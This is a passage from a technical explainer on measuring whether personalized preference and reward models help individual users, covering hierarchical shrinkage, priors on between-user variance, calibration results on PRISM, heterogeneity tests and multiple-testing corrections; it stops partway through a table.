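| Partial pooling, normal distribution on log-odds | 3.8 points | 29% |

Both versions are much more accurate than the raw rates on average. The normal version moves the estimates closer to the mean and has the smallest typical error, but its estimate for Clemente, the best hitter in the group, is about as far off as his raw rate.

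To fit such a model, Stan draws thousands of combinations of parameters in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and the priors. The draws for one user's gain form its posterior distribution. The evaluator can convert each draw into percentage points by calculating the accuracy it implies for both models. With small samples per user, Stan has trouble exploring values of τ near zero, because the user terms must then lie very close together. In the baseball example, writing the model directly produced 87 warnings about this problem. The usual remedy is to write each user term as τ times a standard normal variable.

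*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with the cluster bootstrap on tests of AI agents. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as the bootstrap's when the amount of data changed. The bootstrap makes fewer assumptions, however, and remains a useful check on the average gain.

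If results vary more than the model allows, the evaluator can add a parameter for the extra variation. Buran and Čadek do this for repeated runs of AI agents in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. With the extra parameter, their model fit the data markedly better on both benchmarks they examined.

### How much the prior on τ matters

The weight depends on τ, which is hard to estimate precisely from sparse data. Suppose 200 users have 15 comparisons each and the true τ is 5 points. A 95% interval for τ would typically run from 0 to about 7.5 points. Across that interval, the estimate for the user with a raw gain of 20 points ranges from 2 to 7 points.

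Empirical Bayes methods usually estimate τ² by subtracting the average *V* from the variance of the raw gains, and set the result to zero if it is negative. With seven comparisons from each of the 200 users, the estimate is set to zero about one time in five even though τ is 5 points. Every user then gets the same estimated gain, so personalization appears to help everyone equally.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains that the data can never rule out a τ of zero. The prior on τ matters most when there are few groups or when τ is close to zero. In his example, a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools, a uniform prior on τ gave a posterior that covered 0 to about 20 test points. Two inverse-gamma priors, which many analysts had regarded as neutral, largely determined the result and pulled the schools' estimates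 closer together. Gelman recommends a uniform prior in ordinary cases and a half-*t* prior, which has a broad peak at zero and a long tail, when there are few groups.

In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-*t* priors usually gave less biased estimates of τ, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

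*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a 2018 post on Gelman's blog, favors a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. It also describes priors that keep a single best estimate of τ from being zero, which would prevent the false conclusion that all users gain equally.

A prior on τ with a scale of 1 is too loose for per-user gains. Its median is 0.67 in log-odds, or about 16 points near 60% accuracy, whereas a τ of 5 points is only about 0.2. A scale of 0.25 or 0.5 is more realistic. The choice matters less with hundreds of users than it did with eight schools, but the evaluator should still repeat the analysis with a tighter and a looser prior and report how much the individual estimates change.

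### PEBS: learning how 1,394 people use a rating scale

*PEBS* applies partial pooling to PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100. Some people give nearly everything 80 or more, others rarely go above 60, and some use the whole scale, so a single conversion from a reward model's scores to ratings fits none of them well.

The method starts with a reward model trained on everybody's preferences and leaves it unchanged. For each person it fits a straight line:

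rating = slope × model score + baseline + noise

The slope is how many points this person's rating changes for each unit of model score, and the baseline is the rating they give an answer with a score of zero. The method then shrinks each person's slope and baseline separately toward the population values, using the weight derived above. If a person rated few answers, or only answers with similar model scores, their slope is noisy and the method shrinks it more.

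The test used five-fold cross-validation on 1,394 people with at least six ratings each:

| Calibration | Typical error on held-out ratings | Compared with shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 points | 6.3% higher |
| One shared line | 25.52 points | |
| Separate line per person, no pooling | 23.73 points | 7.02% lower |
| Separate line per person, with shrinkage | 23.33 points | 8.58% lower |

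The reduction is 8.58%, with an interval of 7.59% to 9.42% from a cluster bootstrap by user. This is about 2.2 points on the 100-point scale. Most of it comes from fitting separate lines, and shrinkage adds another 0.4 points.

The cross-validation split ratings at random, so ratings from one conversation, or even one turn, could be in both the training and the test data. The reduction was 7.55% when the method predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% (5.17% to 6.63%) when it predicted ratings from conversations it hadn't seen. The second figure better indicates how well the calibration would work in a new conversation. On that stricter test, P-GenRM, a competing method that sorts users into learned types, achieved a reduction of 8.13%, though it needs extra computation for each prediction.

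Without pooling, separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while lines fitted with shrinkage beat it from five ratings onward. Near three ratings, however, shrinkage did worse than the shared line. *PEBS* attributes this to the trade-off between bias and variance, but a correctly weighted estimate shouldn't do worse than complete pooling on average, since it can give a person's own ratings zero weight. The weights were probably wrong for such short histories. The paper recommends using the shared line until a person has given five ratings.

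A threshold of five ratings would be far too low for per-user gains. In PRISM, the standard deviation is about 10.8 points for people's baselines and about 23.5 for single ratings around the fitted line. By the formula for the weight, the population's information about a baseline counts only as much as about five of a person's own ratings (23.5² divided by 10.8²). For a gain with τ = 5 points, it counted as much as 80 comparisons.

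*PEBS* also gives a way to forecast its benefit from a short pilot, using estimates of the noise, the spread of slopes and baselines, and the number of ratings per person. It predicted a reduction of 8.43% on PRISM, where the observed reduction was 8.58%, and its predictions for three other datasets were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed values. One of those matches is uninformative because the dataset's groups were so large that there was hardly any shrinkage.

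The forecast failed on MultiPref, where annotators express preferences on a five-point scale. It predicted a 17.96% reduction, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. The formula assumes roughly normal ratings, and five ordered categories don't fit that assumption. A comparison has only two outcomes, so the case for using a count model is even stronger when evaluating per-user gains.

### Why better calibration changes no predicted choice

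The largest part of the improvement comes from people's baselines. The error fell by 7.46% when *PEBS* adjusted only the baselines and by 0.74% when it adjusted only the slopes. The baseline improvement appears even if the reward model's scores are shuffled, because it depends only on whether a person tends to give high or low ratings, not on which answers they like.

A better estimate of a person's baseline can't help predict which of two answers they will choose. Suppose the reward model gives the answers scores of 1 and 2. For a person with a slope of 10 and a baseline of 50, the predicted ratings are 60 and 70. For a person with a slope of 4 and a baseline of 75, they are 79 and 83. Both people should prefer the second answer, because the baseline raises both ratings equally and a positive slope changes only the size of the difference. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and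 just one of the 1,394 people had one.

Accuracy on pairs was therefore 68.34% both with and without personal calibration. The two models had no discordant comparisons, so every user's gain was zero. A smaller rating error can be useful for other purposes, such as training methods that use the size of a score difference, but it isn't evidence that a model predicts people's choices better.

The average log-likelihood of the recorded preferences, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the answers people chose, did improve by 5.7%. The median improvement was near zero, and *PEBS* attributes the average gain to a minority of people with unusual baselines. But a person's baseline cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so the gain must come from the slopes.

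*PEBS* also used calibrated scores to relabel preference pairs and then trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. None of the test users appeared in the training data, so this is an improvement in a shared model and not a per-user gain.

### What unusual users lose

Shrinkage lowers the average error but makes errors larger for people who differ from the majority. Suppose a user truly loses 13 points from personalization in a population where the average gain is 2 points and τ is 5. With 15 comparisons, this user's raw gain averages −13 but the shrunken estimate averages −0.4, so a serious loss looks like almost no effect.

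The interval won't warn the evaluator either. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, point out that intervals from a hierarchical model contain the true value too rarely for groups far from the average and too often for groups close to it. For 15 comparisons, the normal approximation gives:

| User's true gain | How often the 95% interval contains it |
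|---|---|
| 2 points (the average) | almost 100% |
| −3 or 7 points | over 99% |
| −8 or 12 points | about 62% |
| −13 or 17 points | about 2% |

Coverage over the whole population is the nominal 95%, but it is nearly perfect for ordinary users and fails for the users an evaluator looking for harm would most want to find.

*PEBS* reports that its method had a lower rating error than the shared line for 71.9% of people and a higher one for 28.1%. This comparison can't show what people lose by being pulled toward the majority, because the shared line is completely pooled, although *PEBS* presents the 28.1% as the harm shrinkage does to minority raters. The comparison with the unpooled lines is more relevant. Shrinkage beat them for 77.3% of people, which leaves up to 22.7% whose own data alone predicted better, in some cases because of chance in the held-out ratings. *PEBS* recommends a separate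 check on minority raters if a decision depends on people with extreme values.

### Can a better model protect them?

One remedy is to shrink each user's estimate toward the average of similar people instead of the average of everyone. If users who write in Hindi lose 8 points on average, the estimate for one of them should start from −8. In the formula, μ becomes a prediction from the user's characteristics, which statisticians call covariates. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests this idea for people who have made few or no choices yet. It estimates the population average and spread from other people's choices, with and without personal details, and compares the results with priors written by a language model.

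Covariates help only if they predict the gain. *PEBS* tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency on PRISM. Only gender was detectably related to people's baselines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The user's own *d* is a more promising covariate for gains, since neither a gain nor a loss can exceed it.

The number of comparisons should usually be a covariate too, because people who use a service heavily may do so because it suits them. In the earlier example of ten heavy users who gain 12 points and 90 light users who gain nothing, weighting every comparison equally gives a population mean of 7.5 points. Standard shrinkage then pulls the light users' estimates up to about 7 points.

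Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied estimates of how often poor children in each US neighborhood later earn high incomes. Neighborhoods with few poor children had noisier estimates but better prospects, so standard shrinkage pulled their estimates too low. For a few of the measures, choosing neighborhoods by their shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones. Chen's method lets the mean and spread of the true values depend on each estimate's precision. In simulations, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error, compared with 70% on average for the standard method.

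Another remedy replaces the normal distribution of true gains with one that has heavier tails, such as a *t* distribution, so that very unusual users are less surprising. This works only if the user's own data are clear enough. Take a user with an observed gain of −15 points, and compare a normal distribution with a *t* distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 5 points:

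| Comparisons from the user | Estimate with a normal distribution | Estimate with a *t* distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |
| 200 | −10.1 points | −12.2 points |

With 200 comparisons, the heavier tails bring the estimate closer to the user's own result. With 20, they move it slightly further away, because the *t* distribution also places more users close to the average, and an observed loss of 15 points could easily be bad luck. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) develops intervals that protect outlying groups while still borrowing strength for ordinary ones, but no method can treat a user as an outlier when the data don't show that the user is one.

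Robust intervals don't require true effects to be normally distributed. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) showed that when they aren't, the standard 95% interval may contain only 74% of them, even on average. The paper's rule of thumb is that the shortfall stays below 5 percentage points if the weight *w* is at least 0.3. With *d* = 0.2, reaching that weight takes 35 comparisons per user if τ is 5 points and nine if τ is 10. The user with 15 comparisons has a weight of 0.16, which is below the threshold.

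Their solution keeps the shrunken estimate but widens the interval enough to guarantee average coverage for any distribution of gains with the same variance and tail heaviness. If gains are in fact normally distributed, the interval widens only slightly, from ±9 to at most ±10 points for the user with 15 comparisons. In simulations with ten observations per group, coverage was at least 91.8% when the noise was normal and 87.8% when it was strongly skewed, so the guarantee is only approximate for short histories.

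The guarantee still applies to the average user. For the user who loses 13 points, an interval of ±10 points would miss the true gain more than 90% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that researchers who shrink estimates have already decided to put performance across the group ahead of performance for each member, so the intervals should follow the same principle. They add that including a characteristic such as gender as a covariate extends the guarantee to the average within each gender.

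That argument is reasonable for a report on users in general, but not for deciding whether to switch personalization off for Ruth. For such decisions, Yu and Hoff construct intervals that use the other users' data but still have 95% coverage for every user, whatever that user's true gain. The intervals are narrower for users whose results are close to the average and wider for users whose results are far from it.

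The interval can be shortened only slightly, though. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result by the statistician John Pratt that no interval with guaranteed 95% coverage can have an expected length more than 15% shorter than the ordinary interval's. For 15 comparisons, the ordinary interval is about ±23 points. Yu and Hoff's method would reduce it to about ±19 for a user whose observed gain equals the average. Narrowing it much further for every user, including unusual ones, requires more comparisons from each of them.

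## Do gains really differ between users, and how many users benefit?

If personalization neither helps nor harms anyone, and each user has 15 held-out comparisons with *d* = 0.2, about 38% of users will still appear to gain, 38% will appear to lose, and 24% will show no net change. About one user in 14 will appear to gain 20 points or more, and just as many will appear to lose that much. A histogram of these gains would look like good evidence that personalization helps some people and harms others, even though all of the variation is due to chance.

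To find out how many users benefit, an evaluator has to estimate the distribution of true gains across users. This is possible with enough users, even if each supplies too little data to measure that user's gain. Numbers without a named source are calculations under the stated assumptions.

### Raw gains vary too much, shrunken gains too little

Take the population used earlier, in which true gains follow a normal curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation (τ) of 5. In this population 66% of users truly benefit. The table shows what an evaluator with 15 comparisons per user would find by counting estimates:

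| | True gains | Raw gains | Shrunken gains | Constrained estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 5 points | 12.5 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| Users above zero | 66% | 45% (and 22% at exactly zero) | 84% | 67% |
| Users gaining more than 10 points | 5% | 25% | almost none | 4% |
| Users losing more than 5 points | 8% | 33% | almost none | 6% |

The raw gains include noise from 15 comparisons as well as real differences between users, so they exaggerate the number of users with large gains and losses. Shrinking them with the weight *w* derived earlier gives the best guess for each user, but it overcorrects the spread across users because these guesses vary less than the true gains.

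The last column comes from constrained Bayes estimation, a method from the 1980s that stretches the shrunken estimates until they vary as much as the true gains. If all users have the same number of comparisons, the weight simply becomes √*w*:

constrained estimate = μ + √*w* (*ĝ* − μ)

With *w* = 0.158, a raw gain of 20 points becomes 9.1 points under the constrained estimate and 4.8 under the shrunken estimate. The constrained estimates give nearly the right share of users who benefit, but they are less accurate for individual users. Their typical error is 5.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the shrunken estimates and 5.0 for using the population average for every user.

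An evaluator therefore needs different estimates for different questions. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) discusses this choice for education trials run at many schools. Shrunken estimates suit questions about one school, and expected ranks suit questions about which schools do best. For questions about the distribution across schools, a third method sorts the schools by expected rank and gives them evenly spaced values from the estimated distribution.

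If the only goal is to estimate how many users benefit, it is easier to average each user's probability of having a positive true gain. A hierarchical model gives these probabilities, such as the 85% calculated earlier for the user with a raw gain of 20 points. In the example, the average over all users is 66%, which estimates the share who benefit, provided that the model has the right mean, τ and shape.

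The share of users who benefit has to be estimated from the same sparse data. With 200 users and 15 comparisons each, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about half of users to all of them, mainly because the data are compatible with no variation in true gains between users (τ = 0). With 2,000 users, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 70%, if gains are normally distributed.

### The same average and spread can hide very different populations

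The assumption of a normal distribution matters a great deal. All three of these populations have an average gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5:

| True gains | Users who benefit | Users who gain more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 66% | 58% |
| 10% of users gain 17 points, the rest gain a third of a point | 100% | 10% |
| 20% of users gain 12 points, the rest lose half a point | 20% | 20% |

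An evaluator who knows only the average and τ can't tell whether a fifth of users benefit or all of them. The last column shows why it is better to count gains above a meaningful margin. In the second population every user benefits, but for nine in ten the gain is too small to notice.

Deconvolution also tries to recover the shape of the distribution of true gains. *A deconvolution path for mixtures* (2015) describes the problem as inverting a blur, because the evaluator sees true values only after noise has spread them out. For per-user gains, the evaluator proposes a distribution of true gains, calculates how many users should have each combination of wins and losses, and adjusts the proposal until the predicted counts match the real ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces this kind of problem to the psychologist Frederic Lord, who studied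 it in the 1960s for tests with right and wrong answers.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains why differences across a population can be estimated from very little data per person. Suppose a large number of coins are each flipped twice. If about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and half once each way, then almost all the coins must be fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Two flips per coin can therefore reveal a lot about the whole collection, even though they reveal almost nothing about any single coin.

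They also proved that with *t* flips per coin, the error of any method stays above 1/(4*t*) for some distributions, no matter how many coins there are. The error is the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. The limit arises because the data depend only on the first *t* moments of the distribution (the mean, the average square, the average cube and so on). Two flips per coin, for example, can show how much coins vary but not whether the variation is lopsided.

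Wins and losses on discordant comparisons are like coin flips, and a user with 15 comparisons and *d* = 0.2 has only three discordant ones on average. If every user had exactly three, the limit would be about 8 points on the win rate, or 3.3 points on the gain. This is a worst case, but 3.3 points is large compared with a τ of 5.

de Chaisemartin and Deeb (2024), in *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites*, take a more modest approach, which suits sparse data better. They estimate the variance of true effects by subtracting the noise, as empirical Bayes methods do, and they derived a similar correction for the third moment, which shows whether unusually large effects lie mostly above or below the average. Their example is job counseling in about 200 French employment offices. Publicly provided counseling raised employment by 2.4 percentage points on average, but the standard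 deviation of true effects across offices was about 9.2 points. If those effects were normally distributed, counseling would have reduced employment in about 40% of offices.

The third moment is much harder to estimate than the variance. Distinguishing the third population in the table from the normal one would take roughly 6,000 users with 15 comparisons each. PRISM has only 1,396 people, so a claim that most of its users benefit from a personalized model will depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution of gains. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) notes that constrained estimates can also be badly off for skewed distributions, because they match only the mean and the variance.

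### Testing whether gains differ at all

Before estimating how gains are distributed across users, an evaluator should test whether true gains differ at all. The null hypothesis is τ = 0, meaning that every user has the same true gain.

The most direct test works like the coins. It uses the same scores of +1, 0 and −1 as the clustered standard error. If true gains differ, two scores from the same user will resemble each other more than two scores from different users. The average product of two scores from the same user, minus the square of the average gain, is an estimate of τ². The table shows how many users this test needs for 80% power at *d* = 0.2, assuming that a user's comparisons are otherwise unrelated:

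| Comparisons per user | Users needed if τ is 5 points | Users needed if τ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 40,000 | about 2,600 |
| 7 | about 2,000 | about 150 |
| 15 | about 430 | about 40 |
| 50 | about 50 | about 10 |

More comparisons per user help far more in testing whether gains differ between users than in estimating the average gain, because going from two comparisons to 15 raises the number of pairs of scores per user from one to 105.

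Researchers often use a related statistic called *Q*, which is calculated by dividing each estimate's squared distance from the average by its squared standard error and adding up the results. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) explains that in trials at several sites, if the true effects are all equal, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are sites. This approximation is poor with only a handful of comparisons per user. To test whether users' win rates differ, the evaluator can instead shuffle the wins and losses among users, keeping each user's number of discordant comparisons, and count how often the shuffled data vary as much as the real data.

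To test whether gains differ between users, an evaluator can refit the hierarchical model with τ fixed at zero and use twice the difference in log-likelihood as the test statistic. Because τ can't be negative, its best-fitting value is exactly zero in about half of all datasets without real differences, which makes the statistic zero. The correct reference distribution is therefore a 50:50 mixture of zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which lowers the 5% cutoff from 3.84 to 2.71. Software that uses the higher cutoff will miss some real differences that the lower one would detect.

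In all of these tests, similarity between comparisons from the same conversation can look like a difference between users. To avoid this, the evaluator should multiply only scores from different conversations, or add a separate term for each conversation to the model.

A second kind of test randomly splits each user's comparisons in half, calculates a gain from each half, and correlates the two gains across users. With short histories, this correlation will be low even if users' gains really differ. Its expected value is τ²/(τ² + *V*), where *V* is the noise variance of a gain from half the data. With 15 comparisons per user and *d* = 0.2, that is 0.09 for a τ of 5 points and 0.27 for a τ of 10. With seven comparisons and a τ of 5, it is 0.04. A single split also leaves about half of the available pairs of scores unused, so the evaluator should average over many splits.

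### Stable differences that barely improve prediction

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran both kinds of test on PRISM. They studied how strongly each participant's ratings depend on 12 features of an answer, such as its length. They did not study per-user gains. For each feature, their model let the strength of this dependence vary between participants and between conversations with the same participant.

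Weights differed significantly between participants for five of the 12 features, after correction for testing all 12. Length had by far the clearest result, with a test statistic of 103. But weights estimated separately from two random halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.021.

To see whether these results conflict, they simulated data with the same design. With differences of the estimated size, the simulated correlations ranged from 0.006 to 0.044, and doubling the differences raised them to at most 0.133. They should therefore have found a correlation near zero. However, the case for real differences depends on the likelihood-based test. A second method with fewer assumptions was much less precise and found clear differences for only two features.

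Accounting for differences between people hardly helped to predict their choices. Adding each person's own weights to a generic model lowered its accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.02 percentage points. The best of the 12 kinds of personal information that Chen and colleagues tried added 0.13 points, while a better generic model added 1.11.

One reason is that six conversations are too few to learn a person's weights. Another is that most people's weights point in the same direction. On the scale Chen and colleagues used, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation across participants was 0.17. If weights are normally distributed, only about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. The other 91% prefer longer answers to varying degrees, so a generic model that favors the longer answer already gets the direction right for them.

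### Scoring a user with somebody else's model

The third test swaps models between users. The evaluator personalizes one model to Ruth and one to another randomly chosen user, then tests both on Ruth's held-out choices. If Ruth's model isn't more accurate on average than other people's, the models haven't learned anything specific to individual users.

An evaluator needs to compare a user's model with both the generic model and other users' models, because each comparison can catch a problem the other misses. A personalized model may beat the generic one simply because it had more training on data from the same service, which would help with any user's choices. Ruth's model may also beat another user's and still lose to the generic one, because it learned a little about her but also fit a lot of noise.

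Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a method that makes such comparisons easy. An existing reward model turns every answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. The method learns a small set of directions in that space, typically eight, and a score for each answer along each direction. User *u*'s reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights

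*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + δᵤ

The first term, *w̄*, is shared by all users, and δᵤ is the user's own deviation from it. Setting every δᵤ to zero turns the personalized model into a generic one, so the resulting change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributes. Weights can be negative, so the model can represent one user liking what another dislikes.

The method was fitted to two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. The Community Alignment sample had 200 users who wrote in English and had at least 50 pairs each, with a median of 225. Its test set had 9,010 pairs, or about 45 per user. The PRISM sample had 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out pairs, with a median of 15 per user.

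On Community Alignment, the full model's accuracy was about 67%, 3 percentage points higher than that of the reward model it started from. None of that improvement came from the per-user terms, which changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. In the same comparison, LoRe, the earlier method by Bose and colleagues, did worse than the original reward model after a data-formatting error in LoRe's code was corrected.

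Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether something had hidden a real benefit. They removed the method's penalty on large deviations, but the change was still only −0.12 ± 0.24 points. Restricting the analysis to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either. In the swap test, a user's own model was about as accurate as another user's on both datasets.

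They also tested how well the method adapts to newcomers. They learned the shared part from 140 Community Alignment users, froze it, and fitted only the personal deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from the new user | Accuracy with the shared part alone | Accuracy after adapting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
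| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The method probably fitted noise with five or ten pairs, and it stayed close to the shared part with more. The shared part worked about as well for these new users as for the people it was trained on.

### What size of gain could the study have missed?

The figure of ±0.19 points is the standard deviation across training runs with different random seeds and different numbers of directions. All of those runs used the same 200 people, so the figure is not a margin of error for users in general.

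The sampling error is larger. If *d* is 0.2, τ is 5 points and the 45 test pairs per user are independent, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.6 points, and the minimum detectable average gain is 1.7 points. But if the three pairs from each choice carried only as much information as one, the minimum would be 2.5 points. If the personal terms rarely changed a prediction, so that *d* was 0.05 and τ was 2 points, it would be 0.8 points with independent pairs. The study therefore rules out a large average benefit from this method but not one of half a point, and possibly not one of a full point. (A half-point gain would still be larger than anything Chen and colleagues found from personal information in PRISM.)

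An average near zero is also consistent with some users gaining while others lost. Eldagla and colleagues report average accuracies but not the spread of gains across users. Their test data are quite well suited to checking this. At *d* = 0.2 with independent pairs, the product test described above would have 80% power to detect a τ of about 3.5 points in their Community Alignment sample and about 4 points in PRISM.

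A null result is more convincing if the method can find a preference known to exist. The first test used 60 artificial users with different tastes, who judged the same 1,200 answers. The users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs, so no generic model could do well. In one run, a single shared direction was right 52% of the time, while a user's own direction was right 91% of the time. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 points.

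For the second control they kept PRISM's real answers and planted an artificial preference in them. Half of the users liked a certain direction and the other half disliked it, and each user supplied 15 pairs. The planted signal's strength is relative to the typical difference between two answers:

| Strength of the planted signal | User's own model | Shared model | Gain (calc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
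| 0 | 54.2% | 57.3% | −3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 57.3% | +30.4 points |
| 4.0 | 89.8% | 53.2% | +36.7 points |

So 15 pairs per user can be enough to learn a personal preference, at least when the preference is very strong and takes one of only two forms. The control doesn't show that the method would detect a realistic preference, because even the weakest planted signal produced a gain of 30 points. Accuracy hardly rose when the signal became eight times as strong. A useful next experiment would plant signals worth 1, 2 and 5 points and report how often the method detects them, as a power analysis of the whole procedure.

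Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no reliable benefit with the data and reward model they used, not that people lack individual preferences. The method could miss weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model's 4,096 numbers don't represent linearly. It matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted direction, even though their tastes were strong and simple by design.

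### When do differences between users matter for a decision?

Gains can differ widely between users without giving a company any reason to treat them differently. If some users gain 1 point and others 10, the company should switch personalization on for everybody. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates this with two invented experiments in which a shop sends customers one of two text messages. Message B's advantage over message A shrinks as customers' income rises, and it does so at the same rate in both experiments, so a test for differences between customers would be positive in both. In the first, richer customers respond better to A, and choosing the message by income raises average spending from 26.5 to 26.9. In the second, B has such a large initial advantage that it remains better for practically everyone, and choosing by income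 adds nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between a generic and a personalized model. In the population with a mean gain of 2 points and a τ of 5, switching personalization on for everyone yields 2 points on average. A company that knew each user's true gain could switch it off for the 34% of users who lose from it, which would raise the average to 3.2 points. With shrunken estimates from 15 comparisons per user, the average would be only 2.2 points.

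Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, developed a test for exactly this kind of benefit. Its null hypothesis is that the best personalized rule does no better than the best single option for everyone:

ψ = average outcome under the best personalized rule − average outcome under the best single option = 0

Both the best rule and the best option are unknown and have to be learned from data. Learning and testing on the same records would make ψ look too large, since a flexible rule can fit chance patterns. The test therefore divides the records into parts (six in their experiments):

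1. Three parts are for learning a personalized rule and picking the best single option.
2. Two parts are for learning to predict a person's outcome under each option, and the probability that a person received it.
3. On the remaining part, the test calculates for each person the predicted outcome under the rule minus the predicted outcome under the single option. If the person actually received one of these two options, the test corrects that prediction by its error, divided by the probability of receiving the option.
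4. The parts change roles until every record has been in the last group once. The whole procedure then runs again with new random divisions, 100 times in the experiments.

The average over all records and divisions is the estimate of ψ. Dividing it by its standard error gives the test statistic:

*z* = ψ̂ / (σ̂ / √*N*)

Here *N* is the number of records, and σ̂² includes the variation between random divisions. The benefit is significant if *z* is above 1.96.

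Splitting the data repeatedly matters because a single split can be misleading. In data on 647 patients with depression, the full test found no significant benefit from choosing treatments individually, in line with earlier research. A simpler method that splits the data once, into a learning half and a testing half, found a significant benefit in 8% of random splits, so an unlucky or selective researcher could have reported a benefit.

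The joke ratings in the study are the closest to preference data. Li and Brunskill selected 48,447 people from a public dataset who had rated all ten of its most popular jokes. For each person, they kept the rating of one randomly chosen joke as the outcome and used the ratings of 90 other jokes to describe the person's taste. Choosing a joke for each person beat giving everyone the most popular one by 0.134 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.021 and a *z* of 6.5.

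When they repeated the test on smaller subsets, starting at 500 records, the benefit was significant only from 25,000 records upward. Sampling noise alone doesn't explain why so many were necessary. If the estimated benefit had stayed the same, about 4,400 records would have brought *z* to 1.96. The likely reason is that a rule learned from fewer people chooses worse jokes, so there is less benefit to detect. (They tried one subset of each size, so 25,000 is a rough figure.)

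Although a single comparison per user can't separate chance from real differences, as noted earlier, this test works with one outcome per person because it looks only for differences that a person's other characteristics predict. It treats two people with identical joke ratings as the same, and any remaining difference between them as noise. The test can therefore miss a real benefit if the characteristics are uninformative or the type of rule is too simple. Li and Brunskill stress that a non-significant result applies only to the type of rule tested.

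The idea is easier to apply to preference models than to medicine. A patient receives one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done, but an evaluator can run both the generic and the personalized model on every comparison, so the correction in step 3 is unnecessary. The evaluator uses some of the users to learn a rule that switches personalization on or off based on characteristics such as *d* or history length, then checks on other users whether the rule does better than giving everyone the better of the two models.

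## What goes wrong when every user is tested separately?

If personalization changes nothing for any of 1,000 users, and an evaluator tests each user at the 5% level, about 50 will show a significant gain or loss by chance. A list of these users would look like evidence that personalization affects them. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated from the stated assumptions.

With short histories, the exact test produces far fewer false positives, about 1.6 among 1,000 users with 15 comparisons each and *d* = 0.2. But it also finds very few real gains. If half the users gain 5 points and the rest gain nothing, the evaluator can expect two or three significant results, and about a third of them will be false.

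One measure of this problem is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. It is 34% for eight independent tests at the 5% level, 64% for 20, and practically 100% for 1,000. For the 1,000 users with short histories, it is still about 80%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared findings that are false. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users truly gain, and a test at the 5% level has 80% power. It finds 80 of the 100 real gains and produces 45 false positives from the other 900 users, so 36% of the findings are false. At 20% power, it finds only 20 real gains and produces the same 45 false positives, so the false share rises to 69%.

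Controlling the family-wise error rate matters when a single false claim would be harmful, for instance if a company tells a user that personalization isn't working for them. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually enough for choosing which users to study further.

### Two standard corrections, applied to ten users

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 users, a p-value must be at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, to be significant. Fifteen wins out of 15 discordant comparisons give a p-value of 0.00006, so a user needs at least 16 discordant comparisons, all won by the same model. At *d* = 0.2, it takes about 80 comparisons to collect 16 discordant ones.

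Holm's procedure is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It works like this for ten users:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/10, the second with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on.
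3. Find the last user in the list whose p-value is at or below the cutoff.
4. Declare a finding for that user and everyone higher in the list.

| Rank | Wins and losses of the personalized model | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
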